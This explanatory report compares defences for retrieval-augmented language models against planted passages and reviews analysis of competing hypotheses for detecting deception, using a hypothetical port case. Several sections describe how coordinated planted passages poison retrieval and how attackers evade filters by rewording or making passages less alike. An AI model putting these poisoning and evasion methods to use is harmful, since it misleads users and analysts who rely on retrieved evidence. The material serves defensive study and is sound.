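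A model's ratings can match those of expert raters even if the model does not apply their criteria. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared models' ratings of 2,302 outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check to study how the models produced their ratings. The difference matters for sources that no rater has covered, such as a three-week-old website. A model that relies mostly on reputation has no reputation to use for such a site, whereas one that applied the experts' criteria could at least look for a named owner or a corrections policy.

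Another approach has the model read background information about an outlet and label it high, medium or low. The instructions in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) let the model choose "low" when there is almost no information, so an F in effect becomes an E. People without training erred in the other direction, marking about 95 percent of mainstream news outlets as trustworthy, which the study considers an overestimate. At the port, such labels would count against the new websites but favor the newspaper's copied story.

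*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models by giving them contradictory information from invented sources. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media accounts. Because the invented sources had no track record, the models must have responded to the kind of source, which suggests that a fake newspaper would get some of the trust given to a real one. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the models' preference, so an adversary without a respectable outlet can repeat its claim instead. Schuster also developed a correction that cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2 percent and preserved at least 72.5 percent of the models' original preferences. That helps against repetition, but it also preserves the trust in newspapers that a fake one could exploit.

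Some systems build such judgments into the model's internal workings. CrAM reduces the attention a model pays to passages with low credibility scores. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of CrAM with one planted passage among ten. On one set of questions, CrAM cut the attack success rate for Qwen-2.5 from 61 to 30 percent. It made little difference for Mistral on the same questions, where the rate was 57 percent with CrAM and 60 percent without it. When the researchers planted two passages made by different methods, the rate for Mistral was 86 percent with CrAM and 80 percent with no defence. Because CrAM's effect depends so much on the model, an agency that uses it needs to test it again whenever it changes models.

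### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a method that relies on agreement and uses no source weights. In ordinary retrieval, the model reads all the passages together, so a single planted passage can distort its reading of the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage alone and then combines the answers. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare keywords. In the tests, when there were ten usable answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

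The design can guarantee that some answers will survive an attack. If nine honest passages in a multiple-choice question give seven votes to one option and two to another, a single planted passage can add only one vote to the runner-up and cannot change the winner, whatever it contains. Xiang's team calls such an answer certified. With one planted passage among ten, RobustRAG certified correct answers to 69–71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26–38 percent of questions with short written answers. These are minimum scores against any possible attack of that size. RobustRAG also cut the success rates of the attacks tested in the study, which had exceeded 90 percent in some settings, to 15 percent or less. No certified answers remained once five of the ten passages were planted.

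*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins with one answer per document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the language model receives only that set. If two sets are equally large, the system picks the one with higher-ranked documents. In a test on news questions, with one planted document among ten and GPT-4o-mini as the language model, accuracy was 70 percent when the planted document ranked first and 76 percent when it ranked last, compared with 49 and 64 percent for the undefended system. Neither defence reduced accuracy much on clean questions in that test.

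Xiang's team ignores a passage's rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen's team argues that a high position is hard for attackers to get because search engines have spent more than two decades learning to resist such manipulation. That is a reasonable assumption for Google, but a fusion system that ranks its own collection by similarity lacks that protection, and attackers write planted passages to score well on similarity. Shen's method accepts any ranking, however, so a staff could use its source grades instead.

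Much of ReliabilityRAG's apparent strength against larger attacks comes from the rank assumption. In a version for 50 documents, the system repeatedly draws small samples, and each document is 10 percent less likely to be drawn than the one above it. Shen and colleagues report that this version still performed decently when 40 percent of the documents were planted, but they had planted them at the bottom of the ranking. The last 20 documents have less than 4 percent of the total weight, while the top five have 41 percent. An adversary who could reach the top would need to plant far fewer documents.

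Two methods from 2026 also depend on most passages being honest. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of passages and looks for a point close to more than half of the groups. With 20 percent of the passages planted, it cut attack success to 1 percent on one set of questions, with 71 percent accuracy. It guarantees a limit on how far planted passages can shift the combined text representation, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. RAGSentinel measures how each passage shifts the internal state of a separate model, subtracts the shift that all the passages share, and discards the passages whose remaining shifts are farthest from the rest.

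The table gives the largest number of planted passages with which each guarantee can hold. These are best cases, because honest passages that don't answer the question add nothing to a majority.

| Method | Condition | Out of 10 | Out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, by majority vote | Honest passages' lead exceeds the number planted | 4 | 2 |
| ReliabilityRAG | At most a fifth planted, few checking errors | 2 | 1 |
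| ReliabilityRAG, perfect checker | Fewer than half planted | 4 | 2 |
| PRA-RAG, using pairs | More than half of all pairs entirely honest | 2 | 1 |
| RAGSentinel | Fewer than half planted, and clearly separated | 4 | 2 |

The second row is also less secure than it looks. Its proof applies when there are many documents and the checker rarely finds false contradictions between honest ones, less than about 6 percent of the time with eight honest documents. The checker that Shen's team used scores about 91 percent on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores cover several kinds of error, so they are only roughly comparable to the 6 percent limit, but the checker could easily exceed that limit in practice.

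In the port case, four of the five documents (the three websites and the newspaper) say that a battery arrived. The satellite caption contradicts each of them. The four stories are therefore the largest consistent set, and ReliabilityRAG would discard the caption. It would do so even if the satellite company were ranked first, because rank only breaks ties.

### When planted passages form the majority

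An attacker who plants only a few documents can often supply most of the passages a system retrieves. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, an October 2026 paper for a 2027 conference, Li, Guo and Xu planted three passages for each of 1,000 general-knowledge questions. A language model wrote all three to support the same wrong answer in different words. The system passed the top five passages to the model that answered. Over four runs, at least one planted passage reached the top five for 94.1 percent of questions. All three did so for 52.9 percent, which gave the attacker a majority.

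The agreement defences, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, prevented few attacks. On questions where a planted passage got through, the attacker's answer came out 57.6 percent of the time with no defence and 51.2 percent with either method, since the two made the same choices on short answers. They also lowered accuracy on clean questions from 32.8 to 21.6 percent. Attacks against them succeeded 22.8 percent of the time when one planted passage arrived, 51.9 percent with two and 59.1 percent with three. Two planted passages can be enough when the honest ones are vague or disagree.

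These results show that an attacker can get outside the guarantees' conditions with three texts. Most of the attacks fell outside those conditions, so the results don't contradict the guarantees.

The setup made it easier for planted passages to form a majority, because the team added them directly to a pool of 50 candidates, bypassing the first stage of the search. When the passages had to compete in the full collection, 76.6 percent of questions had at least one in the top five and only 19.9 percent had all three. The undefended system still gave the attacker's answer 51.3 percent of the time when a planted passage got through, and the agreement defences lowered that to 41.7 percent.

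Li and colleagues propose a filter, CoordGuard, that treats unusually close agreement as a warning. It works as follows:

1. Score each pair of the five passages by their similarity to each other, multiplied by the lower of their two similarities to the question.
2. Link the pairs whose scores stand far above those of the other pairs, which produces groups.
3. Remove the group that is tightest, closest to the question and largest, using a score that combines the three.

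Applying the filter to every question reduced attack success from 57.6 to 16.7 percent. It also reduced accuracy on clean questions by 13.6 points, from 32.8 to 19.2 percent, so the system lost about two in five of its correct answers. On a second set of questions, which require facts from more than one passage, attack success fell from 73.5 to 30.9 percent and accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

Filtering out the attacker's answer did not usually produce the correct one. On questions where the attack had worked, filtering led to the correct answer 21 percent of the time, the attacker's answer 12 percent and some other answer 61 percent. For a headquarters, a model that confidently names another wrong quay may be no better than one that names the quay the attacker planted.

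### Why true stories also form tight clusters

CoordGuard measures similarity, but honest passages about the same event are also similar. They name the same place, people and equipment, and they match the question for the same reasons as planted ones. If a battery arrived and four local reporters saw it, their articles would closely resemble one another and match the question "Is there an air-defence battery at the port?". The filter would delete them and perhaps leave only a picture of an empty quay, taken after the battery had left.

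Across seven ways of turning text into numbers, attacked questions scored higher than clean ones only 66 to 74 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When always on, the filter removed passages from about 90 percent of clean questions. Of the clean questions where it lowered accuracy, 80 percent depended on a single source of evidence, and the filter had mistaken the supporting passages for a suspicious group. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1 percent, so removing copies beforehand would not prevent the loss of accuracy.

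A milder version acts only when the score is unusually high relative to known clean questions. One setting kept accuracy on clean questions at 31.5 percent but let attack success rise to 33.1 percent. Another disturbed 10 percent of clean questions and acted on 51 percent of attacked ones. An agency would have to choose its own threshold using questions like those its analysts ask and clean examples free of planted material. Both are harder to get for a coast that an adversary has been writing about for months.

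### How other filters compare

Li and colleagues tested two other recent defences on the same questions. TrustRAG first groups similar passages, then consults the model's own knowledge. BiRD checks whether documents rank one another consistently.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
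| TrustRAG, both stages | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| BiRD | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| CoordGuard, always on | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, milder setting | 33.1% | 31.5% |

In the table, the three defences that cut attack success below 30 percent each lost more than ten points of accuracy, and BiRD comes close to CoordGuard's always-on version. CoordGuard's milder version can avoid most of that loss. With a threshold that makes it act more often than in the table, it cut attack success to 26.7 percent and kept accuracy at 30.2 percent. At about the same accuracy, BiRD let 47.9 percent of attacks succeed. The absolute accuracy figures are low partly because the answering model was small. The tests covered models of up to 9 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would cope.

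A smaller comparison included SeCon-RAG, which divides the passages into two groups and keeps the one whose passages are more consistent with each other. SeCon-RAG still gave the attacker's answer 40.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for CoordGuard, because it often kept the group of planted passages.

RAGSentinel discards the outlier among the retrieved passages, while CoordGuard discards passages that cluster together. In tests by Quan and colleagues, with one planted passage among ten, RAGSentinel held attack success to 11 percent or less on every combination of model and question set. When they planted four or five of the ten, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. CoordGuard does worst against a single planted passage, because there is no cluster to detect. With the question and the honest passages held fixed, attack success under CoordGuard was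 21.3 percent with one planted passage, 6.7 percent with two and 8.1 percent with three. The better filter therefore depends on how many planted passages got through, which the staff doesn't know. Running both would not resolve the port case, because RAGSentinel would probably remove the satellite caption and CoordGuard would probably remove the four stories.

Attackers can evade the simplest check, which removes near-duplicate passages, by changing the wording. Such filters barely reduced attack success in the CoordGuard tests, and the varied passages that Chen and colleagues planted exploited the same weakness. CoordGuard worked better because it compares meaning as well as relevance to the question. When Li's team gave each planted passage a different argument for the same false answer, attack success rose from 55.8 to 67.8 percent on the undefended system but stayed near 15 percent with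 CoordGuard. All three passages still had to address the question, so they remained similar.

More deliberate evasion had some effect. Writing passages to be less alike raised attack success under CoordGuard to 29 percent. Generating several candidates and choosing those with the lowest suspicion scores raised it only from 18 to 21.9 percent. The study did not test an attacker who optimises against the whole system, as a well-resourced intelligence service might.

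When a system removes suspect passages, the results depend on what replaces them. Li's team replaced the deleted group with the next most relevant passages from further down the ranking. On questions where the attack had worked, the share of correct answers rose from 21 to 40 percent, and the share matching the attacker's answer fell from 12 to 8 percent. Those replacements were free of planted text by design. When the team forced planted passages into the replacements, the attacker's answer came back 75.9 percent of the time. In the port case, the staff has little to use as replacements, because it has collected nothing about the quay that week except the four stories and the satellite picture.

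## Analysis of competing hypotheses and the possibility of deception

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) keeps all the evidence and compares it with several explanations at once. The filters in AI retrieval instead remove passages that disagree with the others or agree too closely, without explaining the disagreement. Richards Heuer, a CIA specialist in analytic methods, developed ACH in the 1970s and published it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

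Heuer wanted the method to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits, since the same evidence often fits another one just as well. Writing everything down also means analysts have less to hold in memory. Pope and colleagues cite research in which people solving a problem found it difficult to handle four variables and almost impossible to handle five. Official handbooks recommend the method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, note that it is one of the few techniques in the US government's *Tradecraft Primer* of 2009 and features prominently in a British defence handbook of 2013.

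### Eight steps and a score

Heuer's procedure runs as follows:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Rate each item against each hypothesis, and note which items help to tell the hypotheses apart. Heuer calls this quality diagnosticity.
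4. Refine the matrix by rewording hypotheses and deleting evidence that doesn't tell them apart.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses, not to prove them.
6. Check how far the conclusion rests on a few items, and what would follow if those items were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that did badly.
8. Name future observations that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

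Software usually handles the fifth step by calculating an inconsistency score. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe the standard tool, which came from the Palo Alto Research Center. The analyst rates each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low, then rates its consistency with each hypothesis on a five-step scale from very inconsistent to very consistent. Only the two inconsistent ratings count toward the score. In Karvetski and Mandel's version, one item could add up to 4 points against a hypothesis, and the hypothesis with the fewest points was ranked the most probable.

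Consistent ratings add nothing to a hypothesis's score because they prove little. A convoy of covered trucks near a port fits the arrival of an air-defence battery, but it also fits a delivery of crane parts. Pope and colleagues think this rule suits science better than intelligence. An adversary, unlike nature, can manufacture evidence against the true hypothesis, so the likeliest explanation may be the one with the most evidence against it.

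### The port matrix

Suppose the staff in the port example starts with two hypotheses, that the battery moved to the quay and that it did not, and counts one point against a hypothesis for each item inconsistent with it. The three website articles and the newspaper story are inconsistent with "not moved", while only the satellite picture of an empty quay is inconsistent with "moved". That makes four points against "not moved" and one against "moved", so the planted claim wins.

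Rating the sources only partly solves the problem. Suppose a point counts half if the item's credibility is low, once if it is medium and twice if it is high. The three new websites then count 1.5 points against "not moved" and the newspaper counts 1, for a total of 2.5, while the picture counts 2 against "moved". The planted claim still wins, and every further website adds another half point. If the staff traces all four stories to one author and gives them a single row, the unweighted scores are one point each. But ACH has no rule requiring this, and Karvetski and Mandel point out that it lacks guidance on how to divide evidence into items or handle items that are not independent.

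"Not moved" does badly because it leaves the four reports unexplained. The staff can also add hypotheses, such as deception, which explains the reports by supposing that the battery did not move and an adversary planted the claim. In the table, I means inconsistent and C means consistent.

| Evidence | Moved | Not moved | Not moved, claim planted | Moved, gone by Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First website | C | I | C | C |
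| Second website | C | I | C | C |
| Third website | C | I | C | C |
| Newspaper story | C | I | C | C |
| Picture of an empty quay | I | C | C | C |
| **Inconsistency score** | **1** | **4** | **0** | **0** |

The deception hypothesis scores zero, and it would still score zero if the adversary opened 20 more websites. This is an improvement, because the number of copies no longer decides the result. But the last column also scores zero, and so would a fifth hypothesis in which a resident mistook a crane for a launcher, one site ran the story, and the others copied it.

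The staff therefore can't settle the question from the matrix with the evidence on hand, but they can use it to decide what to look for. A satellite picture from Tuesday or Wednesday would distinguish "claim planted" from "gone by Thursday", as would one of the battery's home garrison from the same days. Further articles would not help separate the hypotheses that score zero, because they would fit all of them.

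### An explanation that fits everything

The obvious objection is that no evidence can count against a deception hypothesis. If the four stories agree, an analyst can say the adversary coordinated them. If they conflict, the analyst can say the adversary was careless or wanted them to look spontaneous. If a new satellite picture shows launchers, the analyst can say they are inflatable decoys. The inconsistency score worsens this problem because it counts only the evidence that contradicts a hypothesis, and a vague enough deception hypothesis is consistent with any evidence.

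Heuer's advice is about when to reject the deception hypothesis, not when to accept it. Analysts often reject deception because they see no sign of it, but a competent deceiver would avoid leaving signs. He therefore recommends keeping the possibility open until evidence disproves it, or at least until a systematic search has found nothing. On this advice, the port staff should keep the "claim planted" column in the matrix, but its score of zero gives them no reason to announce that the claim is a plant.

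The *Tradecraft Primer* provides checklists for such a search. Analysts ask whether the adversary has a motive, the opportunity and the means to deceive, whether it has done so before, how easily it could manipulate each source, and how well each source's evidence holds up against the others. At the port, the answers might be:

- **Motive.** The adversary gains if the headquarters sends its aircraft another way, or if it looks for the battery here while the battery is somewhere else.
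- **Opportunity and means.** Three websites cost very little, and the adversary can safely assume that the headquarters reads local news.
- **Past practice.** The staff can check whether this adversary has run networks of false news sites before.
- **Manipulability.** The adversary can write the websites and can feed the newspaper through them, but it can't alter the satellite company's archive.

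The motive and means questions do little to distinguish this week from any other, since a capable adversary nearly always has both. Past practice gives a rough starting probability of deception. Manipulability is the most useful check here because the adversary could have written every item in the matrix except the picture.

Stating the deception hypothesis precisely also makes it possible to disprove. "Someone is misleading us" is compatible with any evidence, but "the battery's owner invented its arrival through new websites" implies that no independent witness saw it. A photograph of launchers on a dock worker's five-year-old account would be strong evidence against that hypothesis.

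The staff also need a starting probability for deception. Suppose the numbers are those from the earlier odds calculation, with the picture counted and the newspaper left out as a copy. If there is a 5 percent chance that an adversary planted all the articles, as in that calculation, the probability that the battery stayed away and the adversary planted the claim is about 68 percent. If the chance of planting is 1 percent, that probability falls to about 32 percent, while the probability that the battery arrived is about 44 percent. The deception hypothesis fits the evidence perfectly in both calculations, so its zero in the matrix cannot show which of them the staff should believe.

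An adversary can also exploit suspicion. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) lists a tactic called the double play, in which the deceiver releases weak, suspicious-looking hints of the truth so that the other side dismisses it. An adversary with a real battery at the port might announce it on three shoddy new websites for this reason.

### Midway as a worked case

Stech and Elsässer of the MITRE Corporation, which does research for the US government, argue that plain ACH can make an analyst easier to deceive. It does nothing to stop analysts from forgetting to ask how often the same evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were false, which is the mistake in the krypton example that Pope's team took from Stech and Elsässer's paper. The paper adds that a country might release the gas deliberately, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours.

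ACH-CD, a version of the analysis of competing hypotheses modified for counter-deception, makes two changes. The list of hypotheses must include courses of action in which the adversary hides or fakes something. The analyst must also estimate how probable each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. Software then ranks possible observations by the ratio of these two probabilities. An adversary must hide the observations with the highest ratios, or fake them to support a false story. Observations with ratios near 1 are useless to both sides. The ranking often includes the absence of expected evidence. If a battery had arrived at a busy port, for instance, somebody would probably have posted a photograph, so the lack of one is evidence against the arrival.

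The paper applies the method to the Battle of Midway in June 1942, from the Japanese side. The Japanese navy planned to invade Midway Island and destroy the American carriers that came to retake it. American codebreakers had reconstructed more than 90 percent of the plan, and false radio traffic persuaded the Japanese that the carriers were still in the Southwest Pacific. The carriers were waiting near Midway, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

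Japanese planners had considered an ambush before the battle. According to Stech and Elsässer, they raised the possible American responses one at a time and dismissed them one at a time, and never set all the evidence against all the hypotheses together. The researchers did so with what the Japanese knew at the time:

| American response | For / against, plain ACH | For / against, ACH-CD | Starting probability | Probability after all evidence |
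|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, then tries to retake the island | 9 / 9 | 8 / 9 | 70% | under 2% |
| Surprised, does not respond | 7 / 6 | 9 / 8 | 20% | under 1% |
| Not surprised, waits in ambush | 10 / 7 | 9 / 7 | 9% | 98% |
| Anything else | – | – | 1% | under 1% |

Either count would have undermined the hypothesis the operation rested on. Heuer's rule is to choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. By that rule, plain ACH would have picked the second response, which was wrong, and ACH-CD would have picked the ambush. But each choice leads by a single item of evidence, so the counts only weakly support ACH-CD.

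The last two columns come from a further step, a Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram of events and evidence with a probability on each link. The telling evidence included heavy American radio traffic in the South Pacific, where no carrier was sighted after 17 May, and air and submarine patrols from Midway, whose range had grown from 500 to 700 miles. The estimated probability of the ambush was 10 percent with the evidence available in April, 70 percent with May's and 98 percent by 3 June.

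These figures are an illustration made in hindsight. Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle ended when they chose the evidence and the probabilities on the links, and they call the starting probabilities notional. The figures don't show how well the method would have worked for an analyst in May 1942, or how often it would find an ambush where there was none.

Their distinction between local and global deception seems useful even without the arithmetic. An informant who invents a story for money may send exactly the same report as a double agent, just as fog and a smokescreen may spoil a photograph in the same way, so a single report is not enough to tell them apart. A coordinated deception should show a consistent pattern over time and across different kinds of collection, while isolated liars and faults should not. The staff at the port should therefore check whether anything besides the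 websites supports the same claim. A false claim that appears only in web text suggests an adversary with limited means or little interest.

Stech and Elsässer's other idea, taken from the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones, is to provoke the adversary into revealing something. They suggest that a Japanese feint towards New Guinea or Australia might have revealed that no American carriers were there to respond. A headquarters worried about the port could send an unmanned aircraft along the coast and listen for an air-defence radar. Silence would be inconclusive, since a disciplined crew could leave the radar off, but a radar signal would be evidence that a website could not produce.

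### Source reliability inside the matrix

Pope and his co-authors share the worry about base rates and also object to the fourth step. Deleting evidence that barely separates the hypotheses reduces noise, but it may also remove the only traces of a deception. A deceiver concentrates on the strong indicators, faking some and hiding others, and can seldom control dozens of weak ones. At the port, the ferries ran on time, the harbour road stayed open, no fuel convoy appeared and no resident complained about soldiers. Each fact fits both hypotheses almost equally well. But if the four are independent and each is 1.5 times as likely when no battery came, together they multiply the odds against the battery by about five.

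ACH-SL is a version of analysis of competing hypotheses that replaces the ratings in the matrix with opinions in subjective logic. The analyst estimates either how likely each hypothesis is if an item of evidence is true and if it is false, or how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. The software uses these estimates to calculate how well each item separates the hypotheses. Each report is discounted for its source's reliability before it enters the matrix, and an analyst who knows nothing about an item can enter complete uncertainty.

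The paper converts an Admiralty-style code into numbers. A B rating counts as 0.8 belief that the source is reliable and a C as 0.6, while a 1 counts as 0.95 belief in the report and a 3 as 0.6. In its example, one source sends a B3 report of a claim and two others send C1 reports. Discounting each report by its source's reliability leaves 0.48, 0.57 and 0.57 belief, and combining them gives 0.66 belief, 0.22 disbelief and 0.12 uncertainty.

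An F counts as complete uncertainty, so three websites graded F add nothing to the port matrix, and 30 would add nothing either. The matrix is vulnerable through the newspaper, because if the staff grades its copied story B1, that story alone adds 0.76 belief.

Copies of a report from a source with a known record still increase belief, as they do under Dempster's rule. Two C1 reports give about 0.71 belief even if the second source only repeated the first. Pope and colleagues recognize this danger and describe a hidden common source as worse than a long chain of intermediaries. They recommend seeking several independent sources for each item, but the calculation gives no way to check whether the staff has found them.

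ACH-SL also produces measures meant to warn of problems. One shows whether the items of evidence all push a hypothesis in the same direction, and another shows how closely each item's result agrees with the overall result. Strong disagreement among the items, together with one or more items that differ sharply from the overall result, could indicate deception or an analyst's mistake. If several hypotheses show such disagreement, the staff may have left the correct one off the list.

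At the port, the satellite picture, the genuine item, would probably trigger the warning. The warning would help if it made the staff recheck all five reports, but do harm if they discarded the picture as the odd one out. Before Thursday there would have been no warning, because four stories by one author agree perfectly. Pope's team supports the measures with reasoning and worked examples rather than tests, and calls for more research into how an adversary's strategic goals should affect the interpretation of these anomalies.

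### Experiments with ACH

Intelligence services teach ACH widely, but it has had few tests, and most of the results have been unfavourable. Lehner and colleagues published one of the first tests in 2008. They presented evidence in stages so that participants would form an early opinion and then see evidence against it. According to Dhami's team, ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, among participants with no experience of analysis. It did not reduce the bias among experienced participants, who had shown less of it to begin with. ACH also did not seem to make participants more willing to switch hypotheses. The study had only 24 participants spread over four conditions, so none of these findings is secure.

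Another early study followed nine groups of three students who all used a shared version of ACH. Groups whose members began with similar beliefs showed more confirmation bias than mixed groups, which supports Heuer's advice to draw up the hypotheses with people who disagree. The study can't show whether the matrix itself helps, because every group used one.

The main test with working analysts took place during training at a British intelligence organisation. Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, either to a half-day of ACH training or to a control group that received the training afterwards. The task concerned a prisoner from a region with four fictional tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts received 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and the share of each tribe that had each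 feature. Under probability theory, the correct answer was that he most probably belonged to the third tribe, at 46 percent.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well items separate the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
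| Judged by inconsistent evidence alone | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training changed how the analysts worked without improving their answers. The ACH group was more thorough but mostly ignored the population shares, which ACH has no step for. Those shares mattered because the 12 facts alone support the smallest tribe about as strongly as the third one. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule of judging each hypothesis by the evidence against it, while 19 weighed evidence for and against. So the experiment is a fair test of ACH training but a poor test of ACH done properly. Nine of the 25 also reached a conclusion that did not follow from their own analysis, whereas all 16 control analysts whom the team could score reached conclusions that did.

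Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami had already published other measurements from the same experiment in 2018. As Karvetski and Mandel summarise them, the analysts who used ACH were marginally less accurate than the control group, and their probabilities for the four tribes added up to even more above 100 percent. Because both papers report the same experiment, they should count as one failure of ACH, not two.

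In Whitesmith (2019), which used a scenario closer to real intelligence work, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. The order effect matters for planted material because an adversary can publish its version before other evidence appears.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) has the most direct bearing on coordinated sources. Participants standing in for analysts received two perfectly correlated clues, so the second added nothing to the first. People using ACH tended to rate them as two separate pieces of evidence, and the tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the redundancy more obvious. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that the matrix encourages people to copy a pattern of ratings from one row to the next, which is how the three websites would get identical rows. Participants also judged probabilities before and after using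 ACH. Averaging many people's judgements gave more accurate results when the judgements were made before ACH, and the advantage grew with the number of people averaged.

Defenders of ACH could reply that these tasks gave people exact percentages and told them to treat the information as accurate, which hardly resembles intelligence work. Karvetski and Mandel designed their own experiment to address this objection. They recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees through an online panel and asked them to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each of the six cases included a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with the NATO grades A1, C3 or F3. Before seeing the cases, participants assigned their own probabilities to these terms, which let the researchers calculate what each person should have concluded.

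ACH did not improve results on any measure. In both groups, the probabilities given to the two mutually exclusive possibilities added up to well over 100 percent. Both groups also stayed much too close to even odds, with answers averaging 13 points from 50 percent when their own readings of the evidence implied 33. The six cases formed three pairs with the same structure and the roles reversed, so a consistent judge would have given mirror-image answers. The ACH group's answers departed from this pattern by 22 points on average and the control group's by 18, a small difference that just missed statistical significance.

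The ACH participants also gave weight to evidence they considered no better than a coin toss. Such an item still had about 30 percent of the effect of a perfectly informative one, toward whatever conclusion it supported. Karvetski and Mandel warn that one A1 informant might therefore look evenly matched against three uninformative F3 informants. The port case is almost the same, with three F3 websites against a satellite picture from an excellent source.

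This experiment measured coherence, meaning whether people's judgements were consistent with each other and with their own readings of the evidence. It had no true answers to check those judgements against. The participants were not analysts, and they learned ACH from a single slide and some instructions during the task.

A larger gap concerns deception. Dhami's analysts read that the prisoner had taken a truth serum and that his answers were accurate. Karvetski and Mandel told their participants to treat the three items as independent. Both experiments supplied the hypotheses, and none of them was that somebody had planted the evidence. The experiments therefore did not test the step that changes the result in the port matrix, where someone thinks of another hypothesis and adds a column for it. Whether ACH training makes analysts more likely to think of deception is an open question that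 a fairly cheap experiment could answer. Two groups, one trained in ACH, would receive the same mixture of honest and planted reports, and the researchers would count how often each group listed deception, how often it was right, and how often it suspected honest sources.

Until there is further testing, the evidence supports using ACH to list explanations but not to calculate probabilities. Even the list can do harm if the staff fills four rows of evidence with one author's work, which the experiments suggest people readily do.

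### Language models that fill the matrix

A full matrix with 40 reports and five hypotheses has 200 cells, which is tedious for people and easy for a language model. Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, a draft from 2026, describe a system called EMR-ACH that leaves the ratings to a model and the adding up to a formula:

1. The model proposes indicators, which are observable events that would help to separate the hypotheses. For three hypotheses it proposes nine.
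2. It rates how strongly each indicator implies or contradicts each hypothesis. The system converts the rating to a number *I* between −1 and 1.
3. A search fetches ten news articles.
4. The model scores how clearly each indicator appears in each article, as a number *A* between 0 and 1.
5. The score of a hypothesis is the sum of *d* × *A* × *I* over all articles and indicators. The weight *d* is the variance of an indicator's ratings across the hypotheses, so an indicator that fits all of them equally counts for nothing.

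The method selects the hypothesis with the highest score. This basic version calls a model about 30 times per question, compared with once for a plain request, and costs roughly a cent. In an optional version, a separate copy of the model argues for each hypothesis and another copy judges.

The design makes the reasoning easy to inspect, and a model can answer a narrow question, such as whether an article mentions launchers, more dependably than a broad one about what is going on. But the formula does not account for source reliability or independence. It also drops Heuer's rule that only inconsistent evidence counts, which changes the result in the port example.

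Suppose the model uses two indicators, a report of launchers at the quay and a picture of an empty quay, and that each appears clearly in the items it describes. The model rates the report as strongly implying "moved" (1), strongly contradicting "not moved" (−1) and weakly implying "not moved, claim planted" (0.5). It rates the picture as contradicting "moved" (−1) and implying the other two (1). With four stories and the picture, "not moved, claim planted" scores 2.33 and "moved" scores 2.00. If the adversary publishes a fifth story, "moved" leads by 2.72 to 2.69, and its lead grows with each further story. Under Heuer's rule, "not moved, claim planted" would still have zero points against it, no matter how many websites the adversary opened.

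An optional part of the system may handle copies better. It breaks articles into individual facts and merges facts that mean nearly the same thing, which would reduce the port's four stories to something close to one. According to the draft, tests of this idea are still planned. For its best questions, the benchmark also requires articles from at least three different web addresses, to exclude stories that outlets have merely republished, but three planted websites would meet this requirement.

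The draft has no results for the method. Its tables mark the accuracy figures as pending, except for the 83.4 percent that a system would score on one set of questions by always giving the most common answer. In a pilot with 79 questions, plain prompts to a model did not beat that figure. The conclusion claims that structured reasoning outperforms free-form reasoning on three benchmarks, but nothing in the tables supports this. No later version with results seems to have appeared. Aperstein and colleagues also cite the experiment by Dhami and colleagues as evidence that ACH reduces bias when people apply it rigorously, but Dhami's team called the evidence mixed and warned that ACH may increase error. The planned evaluation uses articles from established newspapers, news aggregators, financial news services and company filings, and includes no deliberately planted articles.

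*GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that gives the analyst more control over the ratings. A model marks whether each item supports a claim, counts against it or is neutral, and the tool lists first the items that best distinguish between the claims. The analyst can open the source of any item, change the model's rating, add a rebuttal or set the item aside, and the comparison updates. At the port, an analyst who learned that one person wrote the three articles could remove two of them and see the result at once. The tool rightly leaves that decision to the analyst, but the analyst still has to know that the articles share an author.

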